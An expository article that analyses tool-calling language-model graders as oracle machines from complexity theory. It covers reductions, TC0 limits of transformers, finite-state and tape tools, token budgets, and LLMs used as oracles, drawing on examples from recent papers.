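# Tool-Calling Language Model Graders as Oracle Machines

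## What an oracle machine is and why a grader resembles one

A grader is a language model that gives a verdict or score on a candidate answer, which may be a solution, proof, program or text. Developers use graders to rank outputs, supply training signals and run evaluations. Many graders can now call software before they decide, including Python interpreters, test suites, computer algebra systems, and proof assistants such as Lean, which checks formal mathematical proofs. An oracle machine is an old model from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, in which a limited machine can put questions to a stronger device. The model fits tool-calling graders well enough to be useful.

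*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TIR-Judge, a grader trained to write and run Python. In an example from the paper, a user asks for a poem of at least 350 words about the beauty of eucalyptus trees and their many uses. A text-only grader puts the resulting poem at 392 words and passes it. A grader with Python runs a short script, gets 321, and fails it. The text-only grader's count was 71 words too high, so it passed a poem that was 29 words short. Passing a wrong candidate answer like this is called a false acceptance, and failing a correct one is a false rejection.

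The preprint of the same work, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), has a messier case, in which the grader must choose between two letters to a friend. The instructions require capitals throughout and at least 40 uses of the letter O. Qwen3-8B, a language model working without tools, counted one O in the greeting "MY DEAREST FRIEND", which has none. Its thirteen partial counts of O in that letter add up to 26, but it gave the total as 23. It then chose the other letter, which contains lower-case words. TIR-Judge wrote code that counted 58 and 60 uses of O and detected the lower-case words, and it chose the letter that follows the instructions.

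### Turing's oracle and the modern definition

*Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (Turing, 1939) introduces the oracle machine in about a page. Turing supposed that we had "some unspecified means of solving number-theoretic problems; a kind of oracle". Number-theoretic problems here are those that come down to whether a simple computable function takes the value zero infinitely often. Fermat's last theorem and the Riemann hypothesis both have this form. Turing's "o-machine" follows a table of rules like any other Turing machine, except in one internal configuration, o. When the machine reaches o with a formula marked on its tape, it passes to configuration p if the formula has the property in question and to configuration t if it does not. The table has no entry for o, so the machine does not compute the answer itself.

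Even an o-machine with a perfect oracle cannot answer every question. Turing proved that no o-machine can decide, for every o-machine, whether it goes on printing 0s and 1s for ever. If one could, another o-machine could list all the machines that print for ever, and print as its own nth digit the opposite of the nth digit of the nth machine on the list. This machine would print for ever, so it would have a place on the list, say number K. Its Kth digit would then have to be the opposite of itself, which is impossible.

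Turing also wrote that the oracle "cannot be a machine", which seems to exclude Python. Soare (2008), in *The Interplay Between Computability and Incomputability*, suggests that Turing made this restriction because a programmer could build a mechanical oracle into an ordinary machine, which would then not need an oracle. Soare nevertheless counts everyday laptops as oracle machines when they consult the web or a disc, because the outside source is too large or too inconvenient to include in the local program. A grader with Python is an oracle machine in this looser sense. A language model could in principle count words step by step in its own text, but it may do so badly, as the 392 example shows.

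The lecture handout *Computational Complexity* defines an oracle machine as a Turing machine with an extra tape and three special states. The machine writes a string q on the extra tape and enters the query state. At the next step, it is in the "yes" state if q belongs to a certain set of strings O, and in the "no" state otherwise. The exchange counts as a single step, however hard it is to decide whether q belongs to O. In the cryptography course notes *FoC*, Goldreich (2008) allows the oracle to be any function f, so the reply to q is the string f(q). Graders need both versions because a proof checker accepts or rejects, while a word counter returns a number.

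The oracle is usually written as a superscript, so M^O is the machine M with access to the oracle O. The same notation applies to classes of problems. P^SAT contains the problems that a machine can solve in a reasonable number of steps if it can query an oracle, at one step per query, to find out whether some assignment of true and false makes a given logical formula true. A grader is G^T, where T is the tool and G is the base machine, which consists of the neural network and the decoding loop that produces its text token by token. How much T adds depends heavily on the tool. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) reports that tools with finitely many states add almost nothing to the models it studies, while one simple tool with unbounded memory makes them as powerful as a Turing machine.

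### Reductions: solving one problem by asking about another

An oracle machine that solves problem A with an oracle for problem B is a reduction from A to B. For a grader, A is deciding whether a candidate answer is correct, and B is whatever the tool can decide. The three standard kinds of reduction differ in when the machine may query the oracle and what it may do with the reply.

A many-one reduction makes a single query as its last step and returns the reply as its answer. A grader works this way if it translates a proof into Lean, submits it, and passes the proof exactly when Lean accepts. Goldreich defines the polynomial-time version through a function f such that x belongs to L if and only if f(x) belongs to L′. For a grader, L is the set of correct candidate answers, f is the translation, and L′ is the set of queries the tool accepts. The grader can make two errors, each violating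 one direction of the "if and only if", even when Lean works perfectly. It falsely accepts if f turns a wrong proof into a query that Lean accepts, perhaps because the Lean statement is weaker than the original theorem, and falsely rejects if f turns a correct proof into a query that Lean rejects.

In a many-one reduction, the reply must be the verdict, so the grader cannot even reverse it. For example, suppose a grader queries a solver for a counterexample to a claim and passes the claim when the solver proves that none exists. This is not a many-one reduction, because the verdict is the opposite of the reply.

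In a truth-table reduction, the machine writes all its queries before it sees any reply, along with a logical formula that turns the replies into a verdict. The case of the two letters is close to this. TIR-Judge put four checks into one script, a count and a capitals test for each letter, and a letter satisfies both rules only if it passes both of its checks. A test suite written before the program is run, with the rule that every test must pass, has the same structure.

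In a Turing reduction, each query may depend on earlier replies. Suppose the candidate answer is a program that should sort lists. The grader runs it on a random list, and the output is one item short. That result gives the grader a reason to try a list full of repeated numbers next, to check whether the program drops duplicates.

TIR-Judge can work in this adaptive way. Xu and colleagues write step k of its loop as

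(rₖ, cₖ) ~ J(x ⊕ sₖ₋₁),  oₖ = I(cₖ),  sₖ = sₖ₋₁ ⊕ rₖ ⊕ cₖ ⊕ oₖ

where x is the input, s is the record so far and ⊕ joins pieces of text. The grader J produces some reasoning r and some code c from everything that came before. The interpreter I runs the code and returns the output o, and all three go into the record. Training gives full reward only to runs with at most three calls. If every reply were a plain yes or no, three adaptive calls would buy rather little in principle. There would be one possible opening query, two possible second queries and four possible third ones, so seven queries written in advance would cover every path. But an interpreter can return any string, including an error message that points to a line of code, and then the number of possible follow-ups has no such small limit.

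Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) draw similar distinctions in *To Infinity and Beyond*, which studies what tool-using models can compute. They model a tool as a "tool-oracle" and compare models that make no call, a single call, or as many calls as they need. The results for the last group are quite different. Their single-call setting is less restrictive than a many-one reduction, because the model can keep reasoning after it receives the reply.

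### Polynomial time, certificates and TC0

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of length n stays below some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³. Complexity theorists use this as a rough stand-in for "feasible". An algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps does not run in polynomial time, and it becomes impractical even on fairly short inputs.

A certificate is extra information that makes a claim easy to check. For example, finding a factor to show that 8,051 is not prime takes some searching, but the certificate "83 × 97" reduces the check to one multiplication. Goldreich calls a certificate a "witness" and defines NP as the class of problems in which every "yes" case has a polynomial-length witness that a polynomial-time algorithm can verify, and "no" cases have none. Most theorists believe, without a proof, that some of these problems have no polynomial-time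 algorithm that can find the answer without a witness.

Certificates matter to graders because a candidate answer can include one. A Lean proof certifies its theorem, and a list of factors certifies a factorisation. A valid certificate proves the claim, but an invalid one, such as "83 × 98" for 8,051, shows only that this attempt failed. A grader that concluded from it that 8,051 is prime would be wrong.

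TC0 is a class of problems that very shallow Boolean circuits can solve. These circuits are loop-free networks of gates that compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority" on bits, where a majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the length of the input, but the depth, the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, must stay fixed. TC0 comes up in the theory of language models because most of them are transformers, whose number of layers also stays fixed as the input grows.

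Checking whether a text has at least 350 words is well within TC0. One layer of gates can mark each place where a letter follows a space, and a majority gate with some constant inputs added can test whether there are enough marks. Since shallow circuits can do this task, the text-only grader's mistaken 392 is evidence about what that model had learned, and only weak evidence about the limits of its architecture.

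### The four steps of a grader's work

A verdict that uses a tool involves four steps: routing, query writing, execution and interpretation. A second figure in Xu and colleagues shows all four for the eucalyptus poem.

Routing is the decision whether to call a tool, which tool to call, and for which part of the candidate answer. TIR-Judge checks two of the user's three requirements itself and uses Python only for the third, length. It judges that the text is a poem because it is in verse, and that the text covers the beauty and the uses of eucalyptus trees.

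Query writing produces the exact input for the tool. Here the grader copies the poem into a Python string and asks for the length of `response.split()`, which determines what counts as a word. Without arguments, `split()` divides text at white space. "Silver-green" therefore counts as one word, as do two words joined by a dash without spaces, while a dash with spaces on both sides counts as a word by itself. The user didn't specify a rule for counting words. The choice probably makes no difference in this example, since a different rule would have to add 29 words to the count to change the verdict, but it could change the verdict if the count were 348. Copying the poem also risks errors, because the neural network reproduces it token by token. If it skipped a stanza, Python would correctly count the words of an incomplete poem.

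Execution is the run itself. Python takes the script and returns 321.

The grader then interprets the raw output to reach a verdict on the candidate answer. The script prints only the count, so the grader has to compare 321 with the minimum of 350. It also has to weigh the failed length requirement against the poem's acceptable form and topic. TIR-Judge concludes that the poem does not fully follow the prompt. If the script had printed whether the count was at least 350, Python would have made the comparison, but the grader would still have had to weigh the result.

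The oracle only executes code. Python establishes that a particular string, split at white space, has 321 pieces, and the neural network has to connect that fact to the user's request.

### Where the analogy is loose

An ideal oracle is always right, always answers and takes one step. Real tools meet none of these conditions. A tool can be wrong, for example because of a bug in a library. It can also fail to answer. Asked whether a program that loops forever ever stops, an ideal oracle would reply "no", whereas Python would keep running the program. Someone has to set a time limit, and a program that exceeds it may be broken or just slow. Each call also takes time and adds text for the model to read.

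An ideal oracle never returns an error message. Every string on the oracle tape either belongs to O or does not, so even a garbled query gets a yes or a no. The line of Python in the eucalyptus example is missing a closing bracket in the published figure, presumably because of a misprint, and running it as printed would produce a syntax error instead of 321. Such errors are not rare. Xu and colleagues report a syntax error rate of 4.95% for Qwen-3 with Python but without their training, and 1.20% for one trained version of TIR-Judge. A syntax error means that the query was malformed, so a grader that treated it as a "no" would reject a candidate answer that the tool had never examined.

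An ideal oracle also always gives the same reply to the same query. A script that draws random numbers or reads a live web page breaks this rule. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) classes a code sandbox as deterministic and a live web service as stochastic, which is a reasonable guide to which tools come close to the ideal. The paper's main subject, however, is the reverse arrangement, in which a conventional program calls an AI model as its oracle. Each reply is then a random draw from a distribution that depends on the query and, for some systems, on earlier calls. This version of the oracle fits better when the tool a grader consults is a second language model.

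## Specifying the grader, the tool interface and the query budget

The notation G^T, for a base machine G that can query a tool T, is too imprecise to support a theorem about graders, as an argument by Cui, Wei and He (2026) in *Position* shows. They divide a deployed language model into a transformer, a decoding rule that picks the next token, and a context manager, the software that chooses what text the transformer sees at each step. If the context manager can run arbitrary Python programs, the system can compute anything a Turing machine can, whatever transformer it contains. So a theorem that graders with Python can check every computable property would hold even for a transformer with random weights, because the context manager could do all the computation.

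To learn anything about the neural network, we have to fix the base machine, the interface and the budget. The base machine is what G can compute without the tool. The interface covers the strings G may send, what state the tool keeps between calls, and what it may return. The budget limits calls, reasoning tokens and context.

Small changes to the interface can matter a lot when the base machine is weak. *Relativizing Small Complexity Classes and their Theories* (Aehlig, Cook and Nguyen, 2012) describes an old example about machines that may guess but have only logarithmic working memory. Without an oracle, a polynomial-time machine can solve every problem that these machines can. But if they may guess while writing a query, then with some oracle they can solve problems that no polynomial-time machine can solve with the same oracle. Later definitions therefore forbid the machine to guess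 while it writes a query.

### Three base machines

A grader that gives its verdict as its first token makes only one forward pass. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what such a pass can compute. If the number of layers is fixed and the arithmetic uses a number of bits proportional to log n for an input of length n, then everything a transformer with standard softmax attention can decide in one pass lies in TC0. With a constant number of bits, it lies in the smaller class AC0, which has no majority gates.

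The proof replaces each layer with a small circuit and stacks the circuits. Attention takes weighted averages of n numbers, which requires majority gates at logarithmic precision. Since the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the combined circuit does not grow with the input. The result is an upper bound on what a single pass can compute, and it rules out a polynomial-time problem only if that problem lies outside TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta list whether TC0 equals polynomial time as an open question, so most of the supposed limits on a single pass rest on the conjecture that the two differ.

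The TC0 bound also concerns inputs of unlimited length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) calculates what a given number of layers can do on inputs of bounded length, using two problems. The first is to decide whether a path joins two points of a network. For this, 32 layers are enough for networks of up to 128 points, and 80 layers for up to 2.1 billion, with every two extra layers doubling the size. The second is to recognise a regular language, a pattern that a machine with fixed memory can check while reading from left to right. For this, 32 layers can handle up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers up to 440,000. For these two problems, the bound would rarely limit an 80-layer grader with the right weights.

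A model that writes intermediate reasoning before its verdict can do more, and how much more depends on the number of tokens it writes. The survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta gives these results for precision that grows with log n:

| Reasoning tokens for an input of length n | What the transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
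| Proportional to n | Only problems solvable in about n² steps |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the polynomial-time problems |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can decide |

The results for linear and polynomial numbers of tokens assume idealised attention that averages only over the highest-scoring positions.

Reasoning tokens help because they give the transformer a record of its computation. To simulate a Turing machine, the transformer writes down each step, including how the head moved and which symbol it wrote. To find the symbol now under the head, it adds up the past moves to get the head's position, finds the last step at which the head was there, and reads off the symbol written at that step. So a grader with a polynomial number of reasoning tokens can in principle decide every polynomial-time problem without a tool. A polynomial-time tool can make such a grader more reliable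 and reduce the computation it needs, but it cannot enlarge the class of problems the grader can decide.

Developers sometimes sample many short verdicts and take a majority vote instead of generating one long chain of reasoning. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, prove that this can fail badly. Their task is to decide which of two destinations in a network can be reached from a given starting point. One chain of polynomial length solves it. A majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does hardly better than random guessing, because a TC0 circuit can compute the vote and the whole procedure therefore stays in TC0. The proof assumes that TC0 does not contain every problem solvable with logarithmic memory.

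A finite-state controller has a fixed number of internal states, however long its input. Recurrent language models such as Mamba are finite-state controllers because they compress what they have read into a memory of fixed size. A model with B bits of memory has at most 2^B states, and without outside help it can recognise only regular languages.

A deployed transformer also has fixed precision and a fixed context window, so what it can compute depends on what the context manager does when the window is full. Cui and colleagues compare two common methods. If the manager replaces old text with a short summary, the system has a constant amount of memory. If it keeps the text in a queue, showing the transformer the front and adding new tokens at the back, the system has memory proportional to the length of the input.

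### A circuit with an oracle gate

Once the base machine is in TC0, a tool can be defined precisely as an oracle. Aehlig and colleagues define TC0 with an oracle by adding oracle gates to the circuits. Each oracle gate takes a string of bits and outputs 1 exactly when the string belongs to the oracle's set. The limits on depth and size stay the same, and each oracle gate counts as one gate.

Suppose the oracle evaluates Boolean circuits. A query lists a circuit's gates and input values, and the reply is the circuit's output. This problem is known to be complete for polynomial time, and every polynomial-time problem reduces to it through a constant-depth circuit. A TC0 machine with this oracle can therefore decide every polynomial-time problem with one query.

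A tiny example shows how the work divides. Take a machine that reads a string of bits and remembers one bit, which starts at 1. For each input bit, it replaces the remembered bit with the NAND of the two, which is 0 if both are 1 and is 1 otherwise. It accepts if it ends with a 1. For the input 110, the base machine sends this query:

```
g0 = 1
g1 = NAND(g0, 1)
g2 = NAND(g1, 1)
g3 = NAND(g2, 0)
output g3
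```

The oracle computes g1 = 0, then g2 = 1, then g3 = 1, and returns 1. The base machine only filled in a template, "gate i is the NAND of gate i−1 and input bit i", without computing any of these values. It could write all the lines at once because writing a line doesn't require knowing any gate's value. For a thousand-bit input, the query would describe a chain of a thousand gates, but the circuit that writes the query would be no deeper.

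The same method works for any polynomial-time algorithm. A Turing machine that runs for p(n) steps can reach only about p(n) cells of its tape, so a table with one row per step and about p(n) columns can record the whole run. Each entry holds a symbol, and the machine's state if the head is there. An entry depends only on the three nearest entries in the row above, so a small fixed group of gates can compute it. The query consists of roughly p(n)² numbered copies of this group, followed by the input. The combination cannot decide anything beyond polynomial time, since a polynomial-time machine could write the query and evaluate the circuit itself.

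A grader's neural network may therefore need to do very little computation. If the tool can run a program, the network only has to format the question. But this argument holds only if the network already has the right template. In the example, somebody knew that the rule was NAND, and in general the template contains a complete algorithm for the problem. The argument also starts from a string of bits and a definite yes-or-no question about it. Turning a request in ordinary English into such a question is a separate task that the oracle gate doesn't help with.

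One query is enough here because the oracle can carry out a long chain of steps internally, but other oracles require several rounds. Aehlig and colleagues prove that circuits with oracle gates nested at most k deep cannot compute f(f(…f(0)…)), with k+1 applications of f, for every oracle function f. Suppose a grader checks a citation by opening a document that refers to a second, which refers to a third. If the tool opens only one document per query, the grader must read each reply before it can write the next query. With a limit of two rounds, it cannot reach the third document, however many queries it may send in each round.

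### Finite tools and an unbounded tape

Circuit evaluation is a powerful oracle, but *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, by Zubić, Li, Wang and Scaramuzza, examines much simpler tools. Its base machine is a finite-state controller with a set of states S, a starting state s₀ and four rules. The rule δ_in updates the state after each input symbol. After the input ends, the rule α maps the current state to an action, which is to halt, write an output token or send the tool a command. The rule δ_out updates the state after an output token, and δ_obs updates it after a reply from the tool.

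The paper's finite-state tool has a finite set M of memory states, a finite list of commands and a finite list of replies. It updates its memory by a fixed rule as each input symbol arrives. After that, it follows a table Step(m, d) = (m′, r). When it receives command d with memory m, it changes its memory to m′ and replies with r.

Zubić and colleagues prove that such a tool adds almost nothing by building a controller that does without it. The new controller's state is a pair (s, m), where s is the old controller's state and m is the tool's memory. Whenever the old controller would send the command d, the new one looks up the tool's next memory state m′ and reply r in the table and moves directly to (δ_obs(s, r), m′). It writes the same output as the old system on every input. It needs about |S| × |M| states, so replacing the tool takes log₂|M| extra bits of memory, or about ten bits for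 a tool with 1,024 memory states, plus a small constant for encoding commands and replies.

Finite tools can still be useful to a grader. A pocket calculator that holds two eight-digit numbers is a finite-state tool, and it counts as 50 to 60 bits by this measure, which includes only memory that changes during the computation. A network that replaced the calculator would also have to store its multiplication rules in its weights and apply them without mistakes. The theorem shows that some controller could do this, but it does not account for the resources the rules would require.

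The paper's second tool is an unbounded tape with simple commands to read the current cell, write a symbol there, move left and move right. The controller simulates a Turing machine by keeping the machine's current state in its own memory. At each step it reads the symbol under the head, uses the machine's rules to find the new state, symbol and direction, and sends the commands to write and move. When the simulated machine halts, the controller reads the answer from the tape and outputs it symbol by symbol. The controller needs a number of states proportional to |Q| × |Γ|, whatever the input, where Q is the set of the machine's states and Γ is its tape alphabet. The controller and the tape together are therefore Turing complete.

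Comparing two strings, a task that graders often face, shows the difference. The input is u#v, where u and v each have n bits, and the controller must decide whether they are equal. Without a tool, it needs at least 2ⁿ states. If it had fewer, two different strings u and u′ would leave it in the same state, and it would then give the same answer on u#u and u′#u, although only the first pair is equal. With the tape, one small controller works for every n. It marks the first unmarked bit of u, stores its value in its state, marks the first unmarked bit of v, compares the two, and repeats.

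Although the number of states is exponential, 2ⁿ states take only n bits of memory. A controller cannot compare strings longer than its memory, but a large recurrent model has room for fairly long ones.

The interface assumption that matters more in practice is that the input is already on the tape when the controller sends its first command. If the tape started blank, the controller would have to read the whole input before writing anything. It would then retain only its current state, one of finitely many, and the tape could not recover the lost information. For a grader, the corresponding choice is whether the system saves the candidate answer as a file for the tool or makes the neural network copy the answer into each query.

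Zubić and colleagues also show that finite memory alone is too loose a definition of a finite tool. If any rule may set the memory at the start, a single bit could record whether the input is a program that eventually halts, which no algorithm can decide in general. A similar problem arises if commands can be strings of any length and the tool can respond to them in any way. A Python interpreter that is reset between calls has little lasting memory, but it accepts whole programs as commands, so the result about finite tools does not apply to it.

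The construction works exactly in a one-layer state-space model, a kind of recurrent network, if the matrix that updates its memory can depend on the latest reply. With the tape, a number of memory bits proportional to log B is enough to simulate any Turing machine with B states. Without external memory, a network of this kind needs exactly B−1 dimensions in the worst case to carry out an arbitrary transition rule on B states in one update. The tape and the fixed part of the network hold the information that the memory no longer has to store. The paper sets no limit on the number of calls, and it leaves open how much power intermediate tools, such as a counter or a stack, would add.

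The number of calls matters for fixed-memory models too. Malach and colleagues study tasks in which the number of likely outputs keeps growing as the problems get harder, such as adding longer and longer numbers. They prove that a fixed-memory model that makes at most one tool call must fail on a fixed share of sufficiently hard cases. The model can be in only finitely many states when it starts its answer, so it can produce only finitely many answers. A similar counting argument applies to a grader's queries, because a fixed-memory model cannot copy arbitrarily long candidate answers into a tool call. The theorem does not apply directly to the grader's verdict, which may have only two possible values.

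### A single transformer and an agent

In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) similarly ask whether one fixed transformer that writes out its reasoning can match a given Turing machine on inputs of every length. They first show that a transformer with fixed precision cannot do this for arithmetic. The sums 1+1, 1+1+1 and so on all have different answers, but the transformer eventually cannot distinguish them. As the input grows, the numbers that encode each token's position start to repeat and small attention weights round to zero.

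Unlimited precision removes this obstacle, but a transformer still cannot keep a fixed margin between its preferred token and the runner-up on long inputs where a single symbol decides the answer. This follows from a result by Qiao and colleagues, who show that changing one token of an input of length n, other than the last, changes the output of a transformer with L layers by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

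A third result concerns trained transformers and does not assume a margin. If training draws the weights from a continuous distribution, and the number of permitted reasoning traces grows slowly enough with the input, the probability that the trained transformer solves such a problem at every input length is zero. Qiao and colleagues call the assumption of a continuous distribution clearly reasonable, but real weights have finitely many possible values, so the first result is more relevant to a deployed grader.

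*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) proves that a transformer with a constant number of bits can simulate any Turing machine. This is compatible with the result of Qiao and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict, because the papers allow different things to grow. Li and Wang let the context window grow with the memory that the computation needs, and the simulated tape circulates through the window like a queue. Qiao and colleagues keep the whole transformer fixed, including the precision of its position encoding, and give it inputs of every length. Under that specification, transformers are not Turing complete.

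Qiao and colleagues then place fixed-precision transformers in an agent. One transformer determines whether to stop and what to do next, another carries out the step, and an external memory holds the text. Four tools check for the stop signal, fetch the relevant text, write the result back and produce the final output. All four run in linear time and are the same for every problem. Every Turing machine has an agent of this kind that simulates it, one step per cycle.

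The test used 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 30 operators. The tools only fetched an operator with its two neighbouring numbers and put the model's result back into the expression. With 30 operators, the agent was more accurate than a single response from the same model by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. These are not strong models by current standards, but the comparison shows that a better interface can help even when the tools do none of the calculation.

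On short expressions, the agent sometimes did no better than the single response, or did worse. Over the whole test, GLM4.5-air got 83.38% of answers correct as an agent, against 72.92% with a single response. Its mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, but failures of format or length rose from 11 to 90. Each extra call is another chance to produce output that the surrounding software cannot read.

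### What a budget changes

The effect of a context limit depends on how the system may use its context. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies a model whose only tool is a call to a fresh copy of itself, which works on a subtask in its own context and returns only the answer. A grader could use this to check each lemma of a long proof separately. Let S be the maximum length of any one context, with S at least the length of the input. A system that keeps everything in a single context, with or without summaries, can solve only problems that need memory at most proportional to S. With unlimited recursion, the model can solve every problem that takes up to 2^(O(S)) steps, where O(S) means at most a constant times S. However, the calls may have to nest exponentially deep, and the total number of tokens can become enormous. A budget that limits only the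 active context would not account for either.

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) present two theorems about what a tool adds to a language model. The first is about a model's empirical support, which they define as the set of all texts the model produces with probability at least ε. They show that for some problems and some ε, a text-only model has a strictly smaller empirical support than the same model with a tool.

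Lin and Xu first show that the tool-using model can reach everything the text-only model can, since it can run without calling the tool. To show that it can reach more, they use a random oracle, a hypothetical device that assigns a random m-bit string to each input and returns that same string whenever the input is repeated. The tool-using model can query the oracle for the string, while the text-only model has to guess it and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. For large m, the text-only model's probability of producing the correct text is therefore below the threshold.

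The first part does not quite prove what the theorem states. It shows that a text keeps some positive probability, since the model can decline to call the tool, but not that this probability stays above ε. Suppose the text-only model produces a certain solution with probability 0.010, and the tool-using model calls Python half the time and otherwise behaves the same. The solution's probability falls to 0.005, so if ε = 0.008, adding the tool removes it from the empirical support.

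The random oracle is a more serious limitation. A model cannot work out the oracle's output by reasoning, so the proof shows that a tool can supply information the model lacks. This describes a private database or a measuring instrument reasonably well, but not Python, whose output for a given program and input follows from rules that a model could in principle apply itself. Lin and Xu mention the cryptographic function SHA-256 as a practical counterpart of the random oracle, but a text-only model with enough tokens could calculate SHA-256 step by step.

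Lin and Xu also assume that the tool is deterministic, though the theorem depends less on this. If the tool returned the right string only 90% of the time, the tool-using model would still be far ahead of one that guesses among 2ᵐ possibilities. But it would sometimes reason from a wrong string, and the theorem does not measure how often the model's conclusions are correct. This omission matters for graders because a text-only grader can already reach both "correct" and "incorrect" by guessing, so the tool makes new justifications reachable but no new verdicts.

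The second theorem of Lin and Xu fits Python better. In it, the model has a budget of B tokens for the prompt, its own text, and everything that passes to and from the tool. Lin and Xu group texts that carry out the same algorithm into one "strategy" and call a strategy feasible if at least one of its texts fits the budget. A Python loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, while writing out the checks takes at least ten million. So for any budget, there is a problem size at which only the tool-using model can carry out the strategy.

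The budget has to be fixed before the problem size, because the size must depend on it. Lin and Xu fix the size first and then make their claim "for any token budget B", which cannot be right for a finite text-only calculation, since a large enough budget would cover it. The claim that a program uses a constant number of tokens also requires a short input. The number 10,000,000 is short, but their example of a linear system with a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million entries. If those entries are in the prompt, both models use tokens to read them. The tool still saves the many tokens needed for the elimination steps, but the total is not constant. Since the budget counts only tokens, a short program that would run for a thousand years also counts as feasible.

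The experiments used Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, so they measure problem solving, not grading. On 512 hard problems, with 256 attempts at each, the model trained to use Python solved 15.4% that the text-only model never solved, while the text-only model solved 1.8% that the tool-using model never did. Chance and differences in training could explain the second figure, but access to a tool does not guarantee that a model keeps all its old abilities. The tool-using model was also ahead by about 9% on the problems that depend most on abstract insight, so its advantage was not confined to problems that suit direct calculation.

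### When a program queries the language model

In the reverse arrangement, an ordinary program is in control and a language model is the oracle, whose replies are random draws. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (Wang, 2026) adds a charge for every token the program sends or receives. The token complexity of a task is the lowest expected cost at which such a system can reach a given average quality.

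Wang gives an example with a million calls a day, each with 500 input tokens and 200 output tokens, priced at $0.003 and $0.012 per thousand tokens respectively. The input costs $1,500 a day and the output $2,400, even though the output has fewer tokens. Because of such price differences, which of two tasks is cheaper can depend on the provider.

A grading system can take either form. To check a 40-line proof, for example, the language model in G^T reads the proof and selects which lines to test with a tool. In Wang's arrangement, a fixed program queries the language model on whether each line follows from the earlier ones, and rejects the proof if any reply is no. The program checks every line, which removes the risk of skipping one. But the replies now come from the language model, the least reliable part of the system, and the program cannot detect a wrong reply.

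Repeating the question would solve this if the oracle had what Wang calls bounded error, meaning that for every query the reply is right with probability at least ½ + η, for some fixed η > 0, and repeated replies are independent. A majority vote over n replies is then wrong with probability at most e^(−2η²n). With η = 0.1, 500 replies would bring the error below 1 in 20,000. Wang concludes that language models do not meet this condition because they are open-ended systems without a fixed criterion of correctness. That reason is weaker for a proof, where each line either follows or does not. The condition can still fail there, because a model may misread a particular line nearly every time, and a majority vote would then confirm the mistake.

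### Existence and training

Nearly all these theorems show that a suitable base machine exists, but not that training will find it. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove that a single transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt. They add that this does not imply that a transformer effectively learns to do so. Zubić and colleagues likewise limit their claims to what a controller can express. A grader with Python may have the capacity to write the right script for every candidate answer and still write the wrong one most of the time.

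Theory sometimes predicts what happens in training. In experiments on regular languages, Merrill and Sabharwal found that the depth their theory calls for closely matched the depth transformers needed to learn the task. Malach and colleagues prove that, for any task an algorithm can solve, they can construct training examples from which a simple learner with fixed memory learns a method that works on problems of any size, provided it can call a memory tool repeatedly. The examples record every step of a Turing machine that already solves the task. The learner matches strings against these records and succeeds once it has seen most of the machine's rules in use.

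Their experiments with real networks show that this can work well. One task is essentially the circuit evaluation described above, except that the tool only searches the text and the network has to do the logic itself. Here too, the researchers wrote a program that solved the task and trained the networks to imitate it. After training on circuits with up to 10 nodes, Mamba evaluated 1,000-node circuits correctly 98% of the time, compared with 5% for Pythia, a transformer.

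They also tried more realistic examples, taken from a separate coding agent's attempts to repair a bug that ran through several files. A Mamba model trained on the agent's attempts kept more of its accuracy than Pythia on codebases larger than any in training, although Pythia did better on small ones. The researchers kept only the attempts that fixed the bug, which they could check automatically. A developer training a grader for proofs in ordinary prose has no equally simple way to decide which attempts to keep.

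## Deciding which checks a tool can settle

A tool often settles a narrower question than the one the user asked. Suppose a candidate answer is a program that should sort any list. Running it in Python can show that it sorts one particular list, and a test suite can show that it sorts 200. But the specification, meaning what a candidate answer must satisfy to count as correct, covers every list. A Lean proof could show that the program sorts every list, if someone found one.

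### Running a program for a limited time

A code interpreter can always determine whether program M, given input x, produces output y within t steps by running M for t steps. A "no" means that M either produced something else or had not finished by then. How hard the problem is depends on how the query represents t.

In unary notation, t is a row of t marks, so a limit of 1,000 steps takes 1,000 symbols. The query is at least as long as the run, so a machine can simulate the run in time polynomial in the query's length. The problem is also complete for polynomial time. If M solves a problem within p(n) steps on inputs of length n, the reduction produces a query containing M, the input, the output "yes" and p(n) marks. An interpreter with a unary step limit is therefore as powerful as the circuit-evaluation oracle.

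In binary, 1,000 takes ten digits, and each further digit doubles the largest possible limit, so a query of n bits can require roughly 2ⁿ steps. This version is complete for exponential time, the class of problems that a machine can solve within 2^p(n) steps for some polynomial p. The reduction works as before, because 2^p(n) has only p(n)+1 binary digits. Complexity theorists have proved that no problem complete for exponential time has a polynomial-time algorithm, so no polynomial-time method can replace the long run in every case. Given enough time, an interpreter with a binary limit could therefore in principle let a grader settle checks that it could not settle with a polynomial number of reasoning tokens.

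Real timeouts are written in decimal, so a slightly longer query can allow a much longer run. Changing `timeout=10` to `timeout=1000000` adds five characters and raises the longest possible wait from ten seconds to more than eleven days. A developer who lets the neural network choose the limit should therefore cap it. However, an interpreter that always stops after ten seconds cannot solve every polynomial-time problem on long inputs. An algorithm that takes n² steps needs 100 times as long when the input is ten times longer, so the cap has to grow with the input.

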